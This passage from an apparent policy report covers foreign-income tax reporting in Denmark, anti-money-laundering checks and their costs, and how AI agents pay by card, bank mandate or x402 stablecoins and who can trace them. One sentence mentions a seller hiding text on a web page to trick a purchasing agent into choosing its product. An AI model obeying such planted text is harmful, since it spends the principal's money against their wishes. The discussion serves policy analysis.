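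Mistakes by foreign banks explained most of the rest, about 43 million kroner. The most common was a wrong amount or currency. In other cases the person did not own the account, or the bank had reported some other kind of income as interest or dividends. Taxpayers' mistakes accounted for about 15 million kroner. Some had entered the income in the wrong box, and for others a spouse had declared it.

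The largest differences were the most likely to be false alarms. Only 45% of the audited people in the top 100 had understated their income, compared with 75% of those in the next 1,000 and 81% of those with smaller differences. This may be because a misplaced decimal point or a wrong currency can create a huge difference where none exists.

The top group was still the most profitable to audit. Those 99 audits brought in about 13.2 million of the 18.5 million kroner in extra tax, an average of about 133,000 kroner per audit. The other 444 averaged about 12,000 kroner. An agency with few auditors should therefore start with the largest differences, but it cannot treat a large difference as proof of evasion.

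The errors also make it risky for the agency to send corrected tax bills automatically, since more than one in five of the 3,655 people had declared their income properly. Even a correct report may not be enough to work out the tax. If a Luxembourg bank holds a customer's Dutch shares, the Netherlands may already have taxed the dividend, and Denmark may have to allow for that tax. For 81% of the correctly reported dividends, the bank was in a different country from the company that paid them.

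To estimate the remaining evasion, the researchers added about 25 million kroner for people with differences of less than 5,000 kroner. This brought the undeclared total to at least 87 million kroner, or 16% of the 540 million in interest and dividends that foreign banks had reported for individuals' own accounts. The evasion rate could be higher, because the researchers did not audit people who had declared at least as much as their banks reported.

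Kleven and colleagues had found an evasion rate below 1% on income that Danish third parties reported. The rate on foreign income was much higher, but well below the roughly 40% found for self-employment income. Some people who evaded tax in 2019 may not have realised that the agency now had their bank data, so the rate may have fallen since. A lower rate in a later audit would support that explanation, but Boas and colleagues give reasons to expect evasion to persist.

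### Why reporting works less well across borders

Danish banks report interest under each customer's national identification number, so the tax agency can enter the amount directly in the customer's return. If a bank sends unusable data, the agency can make it correct the mistake. With a foreign report, the agency may have to guess who the customer is, check whether the amount is right and work out what another country has already taxed, and it cannot order the foreign bank to send better data. Handling foreign reports takes so much work that the agency cannot convincingly threaten to check everyone, and some people may reasonably decide to keep evading tax.

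In the Danish test, the share of known account holders who appeared in a report was similar for tax havens and for OECD countries that are not havens. It was lowest for other countries outside the OECD, which have less of a reputation for secrecy. Poor reporting therefore does not always mean that a bank wants to protect its customers. If it did, we would expect havens to have done worst.

Experience seems to matter more for these accounts. In some countries, domestic banks already report residents' investment income so that the tax office can enter it in their tax returns. The estimated share of account holders whom banks reported was 14 to 18 percentage points higher in those countries, after the researchers accounted for differences such as national income and the quality of government. This is only a correlation across 46 countries, but it fits the idea that banks report foreigners better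 once they have experience reporting residents.

Company accounts are different because the people who use them have more money at stake and more ways to influence what the tax office receives. The Norwegian transfer records showed that much depends on how strictly the tax haven enforces the rules. Better tax numbers and software would help Denmark identify an honest customer of a careless bank, but they would do little about the dentist's Cyprus company as long as the dentist controls what it reports.

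## What customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports catch, and what they cost

The account reports that tax offices exchange contain yearly totals, so they cannot reveal a suspicious payment. Banks look for suspicious payments under separate rules against money laundering (disguising the origin of money from crime). American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-transaction reports in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Few of these reports seem to start an investigation, although investigators who have already opened a case often find one about their suspect. The identity checks behind the reports are also weak in places. When researchers asked thousands of firms around the world to set up a company for them, 22% of the replies included no request for proof of identity.

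The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the standards for these rules. Nearly every country has passed laws to follow them.

### From a cash deposit to an investigator

The process begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the bank checks who the customer is and asks what the account is for. The customer is always a person or a legal entity (whether an AI agent could be one is a separate question). Under the FATF's risk-based approach, the bank should check riskier customers more closely, such as officials from very corrupt countries.

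Suppose a café owner tells the bank to expect about $8,000 in cash a week, but later begins depositing $9,500 on most days. American banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The bank's monitoring software creates an alert because the deposits are unusually large for this customer and stay just below the reporting threshold.

An analyst at the bank then compares the deposits with the customer's file and may ask the owner about them. If the owner has opened a second café, the analyst can close the alert without notifying the authorities. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank usually has 30 days to file a suspicious-transaction report, which describes the deposits and the reason for concern. The bank must not tell the owner about the report.

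A suspicious-transaction report goes to a financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects them. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and 464 agencies can search its database. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, investigators also meet regularly in each of the 94 federal court districts to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency.

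An investigator on the café case can demand the bank's records and ask FinCEN to find the owner's other accounts. FinCEN sends the names of suspects to thousands of financial firms, which search their files. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, and firms reported 64,259 matches.

If the café owner wires the money abroad, the "travel rule" requires the sending bank to pass the sender's name, address and account number, along with the recipient's details, to the next bank in the chain. In the United States, the rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more. Without it, a bank in the middle of the chain might see only that one bank was paying another.

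The FATF extended the travel rule to crypto firms in 2019. But if the recipient has a self-hosted wallet, there is no firm at the other end to receive or check the details. The rule also identifies only the sender and recipient, not any software that decided to make the payment.

### An experiment with untraceable companies

A report about the café owner is useful because the bank knows who the owner is. If the account belonged to a shell company, which has no real business, investigators would need to know who controlled it. The firms that set up such companies should know, because the FATF's standards call for reliable information on a company's owners.

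In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms follow the standard. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant said they wanted a company to limit liability, reduce tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents the firm required.

The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Of the replies, 48% fell short, including the 22% that required no documents.

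They also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an untraceable company. They counted firms that refused or did not reply as having followed the rules.

| Where the firm was based | Approaches needed for one offer without identity documents | Share of approaches that led to such an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8% |
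| Rich countries | 7.8 | 13% |

Firms in tax havens therefore complied best. None of the firms the researchers approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by members of the same team, puts the figure for rich countries at about 10 approaches, which leaves the order unchanged. It suggests that havens improved because rich countries put pressure on them. Some of those rich countries regulated their own firms less strictly.

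The United States is the clearest example. American firms received 2,996 of the emails and replied to 660. They refused the request in 324 replies, asked for some identification in 62 and offered a company without asking for any in 274. More than 40% of the replies therefore offered an untraceable company.

The researchers randomly varied the emails to see whether firms took more care with riskier customers. In the international sample, a consultant from a country with little corruption needed 11.5 approaches, compared with 11.3 for one who worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country. Firms were more careful when the email suggested a link to terrorist financing, and the number rose to 18.5.

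Telling firms about the international rules made no difference. When emails to American firms mentioned possible IRS penalties, the share of approaches that led to an untraceable company fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. A similar warning about the FATF had no significant effect on firms in other countries, probably because they knew it could not fine them.

The experiment stopped at offers, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. Some of the firms that asked for nothing were complying with their own country's law, but that doesn't make the companies they sell any easier to trace, and several countries that license and inspect these firms had almost perfect results.

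The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws on company ownership. In this round, 10% of approaches led to an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.7% in the first. The second round used a different list of firms, so the small rise may mean nothing, but there was no sign of improvement.

Supervisors inspect banks more closely, but in an experiment reported in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), banks treated customers that seemed risky almost the same as those that looked harmless. The researchers set up real shell companies, some of which seemed to pose a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and asked banks around the world for accounts. The banks also paid little attention to how much money the customer offered, so greed does not explain the result. The researchers think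 banks may simply follow the same routine for every customer.

### How many reports lead to an investigation

American firms filed 4.8 million reports of suspicious transactions and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year. In 88.6% of the cases that the IRS's criminal investigators opened that year, firms had filed at least one report of some kind about the main suspect, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report.

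The 88.6% figure probably overstates how much the reports helped. Anyone who handles a lot of cash will generate cash reports, and these existed for the main suspect in two-thirds of the investigations. An investigator may have found such a report without learning anything new from it.

FinCEN also lists how many suspicious-transaction reports named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, including financial crime, drugs and terrorism. The counts add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of the reports filed that year. Other agencies use the database too, so the share across all agencies must be higher.

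Nobody can calculate that share, because agencies seldom tell FinCEN what they do with the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that FinCEN receives only limited data on this, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). The use of cash reports is better measured. Firms filed about 167 million from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

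Financial intelligence units in the European Union received almost a million reports in 2014, and investigators followed up about 10% of them, about the same share as in 2006. These figures come from a study by Europol, the EU's police agency, cited in TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*.

The United Kingdom and the Netherlands accounted for more than 65% of the reports. Dutch firms must report any "unusual" transaction, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious, so its totals are not comparable with American ones. The unit received almost 3.5 million reports in 2024, up from 2.3 million in 2023, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025).

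In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American system does not work. Anthony estimates that suspicious-transaction reports led the IRS to open about 275 criminal investigations in 2025. The title's comparison is misleading because three-quarters of the 28.7 million reports concern cash. A fairer comparison is about one IRS investigation for every 17,000 suspicious-transaction reports, though this still leaves out investigations by every other agency.

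Anthony mainly argues that most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime. By then they could ask a judge for a warrant, so he sees no need for banks to report customers in advance. Investigators must know which bank to ask before they can use a warrant, but FinCEN can already help them find it by sending a named suspect's details to thousands of firms. The stronger argument for routine reports is that they can lead investigators to suspects nobody had noticed. That happened in roughly one in nine of the IRS's new cases, and FinCEN does not publish a similar figure for the FBI.

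### Why firms report too much

A bank risks a large fine if it misses a criminal payment, but an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Suppose a payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal, a report costs $100, and the fine for missing a criminal payment would be $5 million. On average, not reporting would cost the bank $500 in fines. The bank would therefore file a report, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 such reports would concern innocent customers and investigators would have to sort through them.

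The fines can be much larger than in this example. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three firms, including TD Bank, in the 2025 fiscal year.

Firms also rely on simple triggers that are easy to defend to an inspector. In *SAR quality over quantity*, an article from the American law firm Adams and Reese, a former IRS agent writes that many reports rested largely on cash activity and thresholds. David Lewis, then executive secretary of the FATF, made the same complaint in 2019, saying that the measures expected of banks too often become "a tick-box process".

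### What the rules recover and what they may deter

The harshest criticism comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concludes that the rules reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that criminals make about $3 trillion a year and authorities intercept about $3 billion of it. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times the amount intercepted.

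Pol accepts that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. In an earlier comparison of several countries, the share of criminal money recovered ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Even at 3.3%, criminals would keep almost all of their money.

Defenders of the rules reply that recovered money is the wrong measure. The reports also provide evidence for prosecutions, and the difficulty of moving the proceeds may deter some people from committing crimes. Pol acknowledges the arrests and seizures but doubts that they do much to reduce crime.

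Counting only the tax recovered in audits would miss most of the benefit of automatic exchange in Denmark, because the money that Danes brought home without an audit yields far more tax each year than the audits recovered. Rules against money laundering may have a similar hidden effect, but researchers have not measured one on anything like the Danish scale.

It is easier to estimate how much crime the rules would have to prevent to justify their cost. On Pol's figures, they cost about $297 billion a year more than they recover. If preventing a dollar of criminal income is worth a dollar to society, the rules would have to prevent about 10% of the $3 trillion in criminal income to break even. The required share would be smaller for crimes such as human trafficking, where the harm far exceeds the income. Deterrence on that scale is hard to reconcile with the shell-company experiment, in which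 a customer could get an untraceable company by writing to about a dozen firms.

Judge and Kashyap (2024) reach a milder conclusion in *Anti-Money Laundering*. They call the system expensive and apparently far from effective, but stress that its effects are hard to measure.

Fast reports can sometimes recover stolen money. When thieves trick a company into paying a false invoice, FinCEN can alert its counterparts abroad, who may be able to freeze the money before it moves again. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in thefts to FinCEN's programme for recovering such payments. Its partners froze half of the money and returned $95.5 million to victims that year. These cases start when a victim notices the theft, so they do not depend on a bank guessing which payments are criminal.

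### The retreat from ownership registers

Governments have also tried to identify the people behind companies by recording them in a central register. A bank or investigator could then look up an owner without relying on the firm that formed the company.

A register's quality depends on whether anyone checks its entries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues point out that Britain's public register once listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring owners and directors to verify their identity.

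The European Union required its members to open their registers of company owners to the public from 2020. On 22 November 2022, the EU's highest court struck down that requirement. It held that letting anyone look up a company's owners seriously interfered with the owners' right to privacy, and that the lawmakers had not shown this to be strictly necessary. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days. Tax offices, police and banks kept their access. A 2024 directive also lets people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, get access.

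The United States has retreated further. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN for a register that was never open to the public. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. According to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans have already submitted. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

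The Treasury argues that the change spares millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without harming national security. On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule. They accuse the Treasury of using a regulation to repeal a law that Congress passed, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). If the states win after FinCEN has deleted the data, companies may have to submit it again.

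The exemption removes the easiest check on the firms that did badly in the shell-company experiment. American banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, but they have no complete register to check the answers against.

### The cost to governments and banks

Anthony cites an estimate that American financial firms spend $59 billion a year complying with these rules. The estimate comes from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services and so has a reason to emphasise the cost. At 11 American banks in 2018, the GAO found that identity checks made up an average of 29% of compliance costs, and reports on suspicious and other activity another 28%. Any duty to verify a new kind of customer would therefore add to one of the most expensive parts of the system.

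FATCA's record is poor for a different reason. Nobody can say whether the law has paid for itself, because the IRS does not measure how much extra tax it brings in, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax ...* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency. When Congress passed the law in 2010, its forecasters expected it to raise about $8 billion by 2020. By 2024 the IRS had spent almost $683 million on it, and foreign banks had spent money on it too.

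The inspector general reviewed an IRS campaign that used FATCA data to find people with very large foreign accounts who had not declared them on the required form. It identified 405 people whose accounts appeared to hold $6.2 trillion. Three of them accounted for nearly $6 trillion, an implausible sum that probably reflects errors in the data. The IRS examined only 12 of the 405, citing a lack of staff.

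Those 12 examinations produced $39.7 million in additional tax, all from five people. The other seven owed nothing more. As in Denmark, a large apparent discrepancy often had an innocent explanation. The average was $3.3 million per examination, so the IRS may have missed a good deal of revenue by not examining more people, though the average may not apply to them.

The IRS sent letters to another 241 people, 34 of whom amended their returns and reported a total of nearly $1.4 million in extra tax. It rejected the inspector general's advice to fine people automatically for leaving out the form, arguing that it had to consider the facts of each case.

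Automatic exchange costs Denmark much less than it brings in, which suggests that FATCA's weak results come partly from how little the IRS does with the data.

### Lost accounts and leaked data

When a group of customers is costly to check, a bank can stop serving it. After FATCA, some foreign banks refused to open accounts for Americans living abroad or closed their existing ones. An American teacher in Paris might bring a bank little profit but require a separate set of checks. The number of Americans who gave up their citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, and trouble with banks was one of the reasons.

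Banks have also dropped other banks. Small banks in poorer countries often depend on correspondent banks, larger institutions that handle cross-border payments for them. The number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Low profits and the fear of fines for a distant customer's crimes each explain part of the decline. When a country loses these links, migrants may have to pay more to send money home or use channels that no bank monitors.

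A customer who loses an account may never learn why, because the bank must keep any suspicious-transaction report secret. This rule stops criminals from hiding evidence, but it also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake.

The data can leak too. In 2019 a hacker stole records on about five million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including account data that other countries had sent. In 2020 journalists published an investigation into more than 2,100 leaked suspicious-transaction reports, which covered about $2 trillion in payments. The reports showed that several large banks kept moving money for customers after reporting them. A report does not by itself stop a payment, and the authorities had often taken no visible action.

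## How AI agents pay, and who sees the payment

An AI agent can pay by card, from a bank account or with stablecoins, and the method determines which companies could report the payment. A card or bank payment passes through at least one regulated firm that knows whose account the money comes from. A stablecoin payment from a self-hosted wallet appears on a public blockchain without the owner's name, and no regulated firm has to take part. Agents still spend little by any of these methods, and most of the stablecoin payments that vendors attribute to agents seem to move between linked wallets.

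Suppose an architect asks an agent to buy a market report on insulation materials for no more than $30, and the agent finds one for $20. However the agent pays, the operator can see the request and the purchase, while the model maker sees only the text its model handles. The payment method determines which other companies are involved.

### Paying by card

The architect first registers a card with the operator's app. The card network then replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only this agent can use, so the agent never needs the real one. Visa and Mastercard both have such schemes. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants agents to pay with a token for whichever card the consumer has chosen.

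At checkout, the agent gives the seller the token and a cryptographic signature that identifies it as a registered agent. The seller learns what the agent is buying, but may know the architect only by an email address. The seller's payment processor sees the amount and sends the token to the card network, which can link it to the real card and to the agent. The network asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. That bank knows who the architect is from its KYC checks. It sees the seller's name and the amount, but normally not which report the agent chose.

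The issuing bank may not know who the principal is if the operator pays with its own company card and bills the architect later. In that case the bank's customer is the operator, and only the operator's records connect the purchase to the architect.

An agent can also type an ordinary card number into a checkout page, as a person would. The bank would have no direct sign that software made the purchase, and it might block the payment. A payments executive told Daly that existing fraud systems treat a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server as suspicious, although it is routine for an agent.

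### Paying from a bank account

Suppose the architect instead gives the bank a standing authority that lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to $500 a month. The operator sends the agent's instruction to the architect's bank, which checks it against the authority and sends $20 to the seller's bank. Both banks see the amount, the two account holders and a payment reference, such as an invoice number. Neither normally sees the report or the agent's reasons for choosing it.

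The architect's bank won't know that an agent is acting unless someone tells it. In a pilot that Daly describes, an agent belonging to Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, managed the euros in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. The agent could request currency trades under a digitally signed mandate. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and compared each request with the mandate, then made the trade, referred it to a person or refused it. If the architect just gives the agent an online banking password, the agent's instructions look to the bank like the architect's own.

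The operator might also count as a regulated firm. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that American rules on money transmission depend on whether a company receives customers' money or has meaningful control over where it goes. An operator that can pause or redirect payments may need state licences and federal registration. One that only passes on instructions the customer has authorised is more likely to count as a software provider. Operators therefore have a reason to give up the power to stop suspicious payments.

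American protections for transfers from consumers' bank accounts depend on whether the consumer authorised the transfer. According to Klungness and colleagues, nobody has settled whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorising its payments, or what happens if the agent breaks its instructions. Regulators have not extended these protections to payments made entirely in crypto-assets.

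### Paying with stablecoins over x402

An agent can pay from a bank account only if a person or company has opened the account after passing identity checks. A self-hosted wallet requires no such checks (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*), so any software that controls the wallet's key can start paying immediately. The person or company behind the software is still the legal principal, but there may be no firm that knows who that is.

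The x402 protocol, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, uses such wallets and puts the payment request inside an ordinary web request. It is named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers set the code aside in 1997 for paid content, but fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic and websites turned to advertising instead.

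Suppose the architect has put $50 of USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle, into a wallet that the agent controls. The purchase then takes five steps:

1. The agent asks the seller's web server for the report. The server replies with code 402, the price and the wallet address to pay.
2. The agent signs an authorisation for $20 with the wallet's key and repeats the request. No financial firm takes part in this step.
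3. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. It learns both wallet addresses and the amount.
4. The blockchain records the addresses, the amount and the time, and anyone can read them.
5. The server releases the report. The seller knows what it sold and which address paid, but does not need the buyer's name.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the web exchange leaves no trace on the blockchain, so the payment looks like any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of authorisation. Someone reading the public record cannot tell that the architect's agent bought a report, or even that an agent was involved.

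An investigator might still find the architect. If the architect bought the USDC on a crypto exchange, the exchange checked the architect's identity and saw the tokens leave for the wallet. The investigator could follow the public record back to the exchange and ask for the name. This is harder when a wallet provider serves many customers' agents and funds them all from one account, which *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes as common. The public record then leads to the provider, and only the provider's internal records can show which customer's agent paid.

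Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. A supervisor could therefore learn the addresses and amounts for most of these payments from one company, but it could get the same information from the blockchain. The facilitator doesn't need to know who owns a wallet, and it never holds the money.

x402 also leaves little chance to intervene. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, notes that nobody reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission. Once the payment settles, the architect can get the money back only if the seller chooses to return it. Circle can freeze USDC held at a particular address, but this does not undo a payment.

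### Signed mandates and the IMF's three layers

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record what the principal allowed. The architect signs a mandate allowing the agent to buy a report on insulation materials for up to $30. A second mandate can record the architect's approval of the particular report. AP2 works with cards and, through an extension, with x402. Klungness and colleagues caution that no court or regulator has yet tested such mandates as evidence. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent payments, reports that AP2 had no widely adopted implementation in early 2026.

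Mandates have an important place in the model that Davidovic and Tourpe proposed in their IMF note. They divide a payment into three layers:

- **Intent:** the agent turns a goal into a specific proposal, such as buying this report from this seller for $20.
- **Authorisation:** fixed rules compare the proposal with the mandate, spending limits and sanctions lists, and either accept it or send it back.
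- **Settlement:** a card network, bank payment system or blockchain moves the money without reinterpreting the instruction.

Davidovic and Tourpe argue that adaptive AI belongs in the first layer and fixed rules in the other two. A language model may give different answers to the same question and sometimes invents facts. That matters less while the agent is only searching, since a later check can still reject its proposal. But a bank must be able to explain why it accepted a payment, which is difficult if the same request might pass one day and fail the next. Settlement is often irreversible, so an error there may be impossible to correct. AI can still help with authorisation, for example by estimating the risk of fraud, as long as a fixed rule makes the decision.

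Existing systems do not always follow the recommended model. In the Kinexys pilot, an AI agent on the bank's side also decided whether to make, refer or refuse a trade. If it used a language model to decide, the pilot had adaptive AI in the second layer. With x402, the second layer may be missing. Some programmable wallets enforce spending limits, but without such a limit the architect's agent could spend the whole $50.

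### When a valid payment is a mistake

Suppose the architect wanted a report on heat insulation, but the agent misreads the request and buys one on soundproofing. The mandate is genuine, the price is below $30 and the seller is not on a sanctions list. The authorisation layer accepts the proposal, and the settlement layer pays the right seller the right amount. Both layers have worked as intended, but the architect has paid $20 for a useless report. The same could happen if a dishonest seller hid text on a web page that tricked the agent into choosing its product.

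Davidovic and Tourpe call this risk the "instruction gap". The customer gives a broad mandate, and the agent then makes payments the customer never individually requested. They suggest requiring a person to approve risky or high-value payments and providing ways to interrupt a payment before it becomes final. But few people would want to approve every $20 purchase, so the purchase of the soundproofing report would probably still go through.

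The separation does limit the damage, because even an agent that reasons badly cannot make a single $3,000 purchase under a $30 mandate. But if the mandate limited only the size of each purchase, the agent could still buy a hundred useless reports for $20 each, so the rules also need a cap on total spending. A mandate that named the exact report and seller would have prevented the mistake, but it would have left the agent little to decide.

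Monitoring payments alone would not reveal the mistake, because the architect's bank would see a normal payment to a legitimate seller. The evidence is in the original request and the agent's record of its search, which the operator has but the bank does not.

### How much agents spend by card and bank

Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in October 2026 that business from agents would remain "very small" relative to the company's size over the next year. A month earlier, he had said that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet let agents control the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

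According to research that Mastercard cited in July 2026, agents were involved in an estimated 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value. This is the closest thing to a market-wide figure. These shares may include purchases that a person approved at the end, so fully independent payments could be rarer. Hobart-Williams notes that some forecasts for 2030 are a tiny fraction of McKinsey's $5 trillion.

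The evidence on bank payments comes from pilots, so it does not show how much money agents move this way. Visa expects payments between businesses, especially automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses to catch on.

### How much agents spend over x402

Blockchain payments are public, so researchers can count the x402 payments they identify, but their totals vary widely. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a report by the crypto firm Keyrock that attributes $73 million of payments to AI agents in the year to April 2026. For almost the same period, Visa and the data company Artemis found $15.0 million of payments over x402, after removing the test payments and artificial trading they could identify.

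| Count | Period and coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026, blockchain payments attributed to agents | 176 million | $73 million |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026, x402, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, x402 on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | From May 2025, x402 on three blockchains, published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

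The largest count in the table equals only about six hours of Visa's normal traffic. The payments are also small. Chainalysis, another blockchain-monitoring company, found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for less than 10 cents (reported in Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Cards are poorly suited to such payments because a fixed fee of about 30 cents would exceed the price. According to Visa's summary, the average x402 payment is a fraction of a cent, but Visa's own totals give an average of about 14 cents.

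The number of payments is a poor measure of demand because facilitators usually pay the network fees, so a wallet owner can create millions of payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study totaled about $356,000. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

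Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside a group of linked wallets. In one case, a wallet owner put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. These made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet, which returned 98% of the money to that owner. The researchers found that 21% of all payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 64% were within a linked group that was not completely closed. Some of those could be real purchases that a wallet provider recorded among its own customers, but these payments are not evidence of independent buyers paying independent sellers.

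Of the $44.1 million, 54% was fictitious, leaving at most $20.3 million of genuine spending. Only about $188,000 demonstrably went from apparently unconnected buyers to sellers listed in the main x402 catalogue. Genuine spending could be anywhere between these two figures, because the blockchain does not show who owns most of the other receiving wallets.

A genuine purchase may still come from an ordinary bot. A script that buys the same weather forecast every morning leaves the same kind of record as an AI agent that decides to buy it. Hodge tried to separate the two, first removing self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under a loose test, payers then counted as possible agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A stricter test also required activity over several months and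 either payments to more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents.

The tests attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million to agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Both tests would miss an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price, so the true amount could be higher. A script that pays varying prices could pass the loose test, which would make the upper figure too high.

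Newer systems may change how payments divide between the routes. The Machine Payments Protocol, built by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, can settle payments in either stablecoins or ordinary money. It launched in March 2026 and handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Visa and Mastercard have also joined the foundation that oversees x402, so card networks may eventually carry some of the small payments that now go through stablecoin wallets.

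### Who sees what

The table assumes that the architect uses a personal card or bank account, or holds the stablecoins in a self-hosted wallet.

| Route | Is there a regulated intermediary? | Does it know that an agent is acting? | Does it know the principal? | Can the payment be stopped or reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card with an agent-specific token | Yes, including the bank that issued the card | Usually, if the agent uses its registered token | Yes, as the cardholder | The bank can decline it. The cardholder can dispute it later, but the rules on agents' mistakes are unsettled. |
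| Bank payment under a standing authority | Yes, the banks on both sides | Only if the authority or the operator identifies the agent | Yes, as the account holder | The bank can hold or refuse it. Recovery after settlement is uncertain. |
| Stablecoin from a self-hosted wallet over x402 | Not necessarily | No firm has to know | Not necessarily, though an exchange may know who funded the wallet | Wallet limits can block it beforehand. After settlement, the buyer depends on the seller for a refund. |

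## Identifying an agent and the person answerable for it

When software starts a payment, the bank's customer is still the person or company that holds the account. "Know your agent" (KYA) checks add evidence about which agent is acting, who answers for it and what it may spend. They can link an agent to someone a bank has already identified, but they add little if nobody has verified that person's identity. They also cannot show what the person wanted. In late 2026 the card networks were still working towards common principles for these checks, and regulators had mostly issued guidance and questions.

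### Who the customer is when software pays

KYC applies to legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies. Unlike an AI agent today, a legal person can own money, sign an account agreement and be fined by a court. Gong therefore distinguishes the legal principal from the "operational actor", the software that carries out the payment. On this view, financial firms should record what the software does without treating it as a legal person.

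In the architect's case, the customer is whoever owns the account that pays for the market report. This is the architect, unless the operator pays with its own card. Either way, the model maker is not the customer, even though its model chose the report. If the money comes from a self-hosted wallet, there may be no customer.

KYC can therefore show whose money an agent spends, but not which agent spent it. As Gong notes, one account may serve several agents, and one agent may work for several principals. If three agents share the architect's account and one buys the wrong report, the bank's records may not show which one.

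It is also unclear what counts as permission. In Britain, regulated firms called payment initiation service providers can start payments from a customer's bank account only with the customer's explicit consent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable saw these firms as a possible legal model for agents. Someone who tells an agent to pay a £20 invoice has clearly consented to that payment, but it is harder to say what they have consented to if they ask for the best price on a report without naming a seller or an amount. Addleshaw Goddard also points out that the individual responsible for such payments needs an appropriate level of control over the system, which seems to conflict with letting the system act alone.

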